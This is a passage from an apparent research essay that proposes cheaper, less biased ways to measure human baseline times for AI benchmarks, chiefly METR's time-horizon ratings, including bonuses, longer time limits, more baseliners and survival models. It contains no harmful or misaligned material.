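*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) counts the security flaws that people and agents find within an allotted time. Each professional found between three and 13 valid flaws. The time they spent actively typing did not correlate with their success, and one did a lot of untimed research before receiving the test machine.

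Most of the agents stopped early, and OpenAI's Codex stopped in under 20 minutes. With a count of findings, both people and agents who stop early get credit for what they have found. METR's time ratings leave out people who stop early.

### Paying people to keep going

METR could keep its design and change the pay. Suppose a baseliner is two hours into an eight-hour task and expects a 40% chance of finishing with six more hours of work. Under the formula in METR's recruitment notice, the success bonus is $400, so continuing would earn them an average of about $27 an hour on top of wages. Moving to easier tasks with an 80% success rate would earn them an average of $40 an hour.

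A bonus of $600 would make the two options equal in this example. The extra $200 would cost METR $18,000 for three successes on each of 30 long tasks. The right amount depends on people's chances of success, so METR would have to try several amounts.

This should reduce quitting, which distorts both the time ratings and the human success curve. None of the studies above tests it. TasteVal's experts and competition teams worked on very hard problems, but they were unusually skilled or keen, so their persistence may have little to do with the pay.

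METR should keep some reward for speed. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, METR describes its present scheme as pushing completion times toward a lower bound on human time. A larger bonus for finishing at any speed could raise them again.

Noting why each person stopped would be even cheaper, and would show which failures should count toward the time ratings. A short form would be enough for new attempts. For the roughly 174 discarded HCAST attempts, two reviewers could each spend 15 minutes on every recording, which would take 87 hours in total and cost $8,700 at $100 an hour.

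People may blame an interruption rather than admit that a task was too hard, so reviewers should check the form against the recording. Having two reviewers would also help, because nobody has shown that reviewers would agree on why a person failed.

### Longer time limits

A longer time limit reduces the bias from stopping slow people before they finish, and it can make each successful baseline cheaper. The table extends the earlier illustration of the eight-hour limit, using the same assumptions.

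| True median | Rating with an 8-hour limit | Rating with a 40-hour limit | Paid hours per success, 8-hour limit | Paid hours per success, 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.6 hours | 7.8 hours | 13 | 10 |
| 16 hours | 5.6 hours | 14 hours | 48 | 21 |
| 32 hours | 6.2 hours | 21 hours | 350 | 47 |

With an eight-hour limit, 16% of people finish the 16-hour task, so METR would pay for about six attempts per success. With a 40-hour limit, 91% finish, so each success costs less than half as much, even though each attempt costs more.

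The saving would be smaller in practice because people drop out of long tasks. TasteVal at least suggests that experts will take on work of this length. Its average cost per attempt would pay for at most about 75 hours at its assumed wage of $119 an hour, since part of the money went to computing.

Timing people on a few long tasks would show whether METR's estimates are biased, even if METR kept using estimates for most tasks. This matters most for the recent trend. METR cites a warning from one of its researchers, Tom Cunningham, that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

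### More people per task, and the same people on different tasks

Random error in the ratings exaggerates the best models' horizons, and timing more people per task reduces that error. Timing three people per task instead of one would remove two-thirds of the error variance and, under METR's correction, lower Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to just under nine hours.

OmegaUse-OfficeVal saves money by adding a third person only when the first two disagree. Disagreement can reveal a faulty attempt, but otherwise it is a poor guide to where another baseline would help. If times are log-normal with the same spread for every task, the average of two similar times is no more accurate than the average of two very different ones. Two people may agree because both happened to be fast.

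METR would do better to have more people attempt tasks near the best models' time horizons. Getting two more successful human completions on each of 30 tasks with a median of 16 hours would cost about $125,000 in wages, using the 40-hour limit in the table.

Timing more people will not remove the bias that arises if the people who do long tasks are faster workers than those who do short ones. To detect that bias, METR could ask 30 people from each group to do the same four half-hour tasks. This would take about 120 hours and cost $12,000 before bonuses.

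If half the variation in times comes from the person and half from the attempt, this test would measure the difference in speed between the groups to within a factor of about 1.4. That is accurate enough for the long-run trend, but it could fail to detect the 26% difference that would change the recent doubling time by 10%.

METR would need to run this test only if its existing records include too few people who did both short and long tasks.

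### Using and publishing every attempt

Survival models address the bias from discarding failures, and they take only an analyst's time. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis shows that counting failures changes the results, but it doesn't show that the longer horizons are correct. To check that, an analyst would need to know why people stopped, so METR should record the reasons first.

The same method could improve competition ratings. The leaderboard of Cybench's largest competition shows when each team solved each challenge. An analyst could use those times to estimate the median team's time instead of the fastest team's, treating teams that never solved a challenge as censored. The organizers would also have to record when each team opened a challenge, or the times would still include work on other challenges.

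All of this depends on evaluators keeping and publishing the details, and many benchmark reports include very few. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of reports on 101 benchmarks for AI models that work with images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the human participants.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for evaluators to report how many people took part in the human baseline, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited. Evaluators should also report what resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the AI model's. If there was no human baseline, evaluators should explain why and describe how they obtained any expert judgments they used instead.

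Readers of a report on human times also need to know what the timing included, when people had to stop, how they were paid, and how many attempts the evaluators discarded and why.

Barry, a statistician who has worked with METR, notes that its public results file already shows whether each task's length comes from human baselines or an estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* could therefore limit its analysis to 96 tasks with measured lengths.

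But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives intervals that are too narrow, because its author lacked some of the raw data on human times. METR could help by publishing the anonymous record described earlier, which covers every attempt, and adding each person's reason for stopping.

The main drawback would be some loss of privacy, since colleagues might recognize a baseliner from an unusual combination of tasks. METR could leave out baseliners' job histories, or give the full records only to researchers who agree to keep them confidential.
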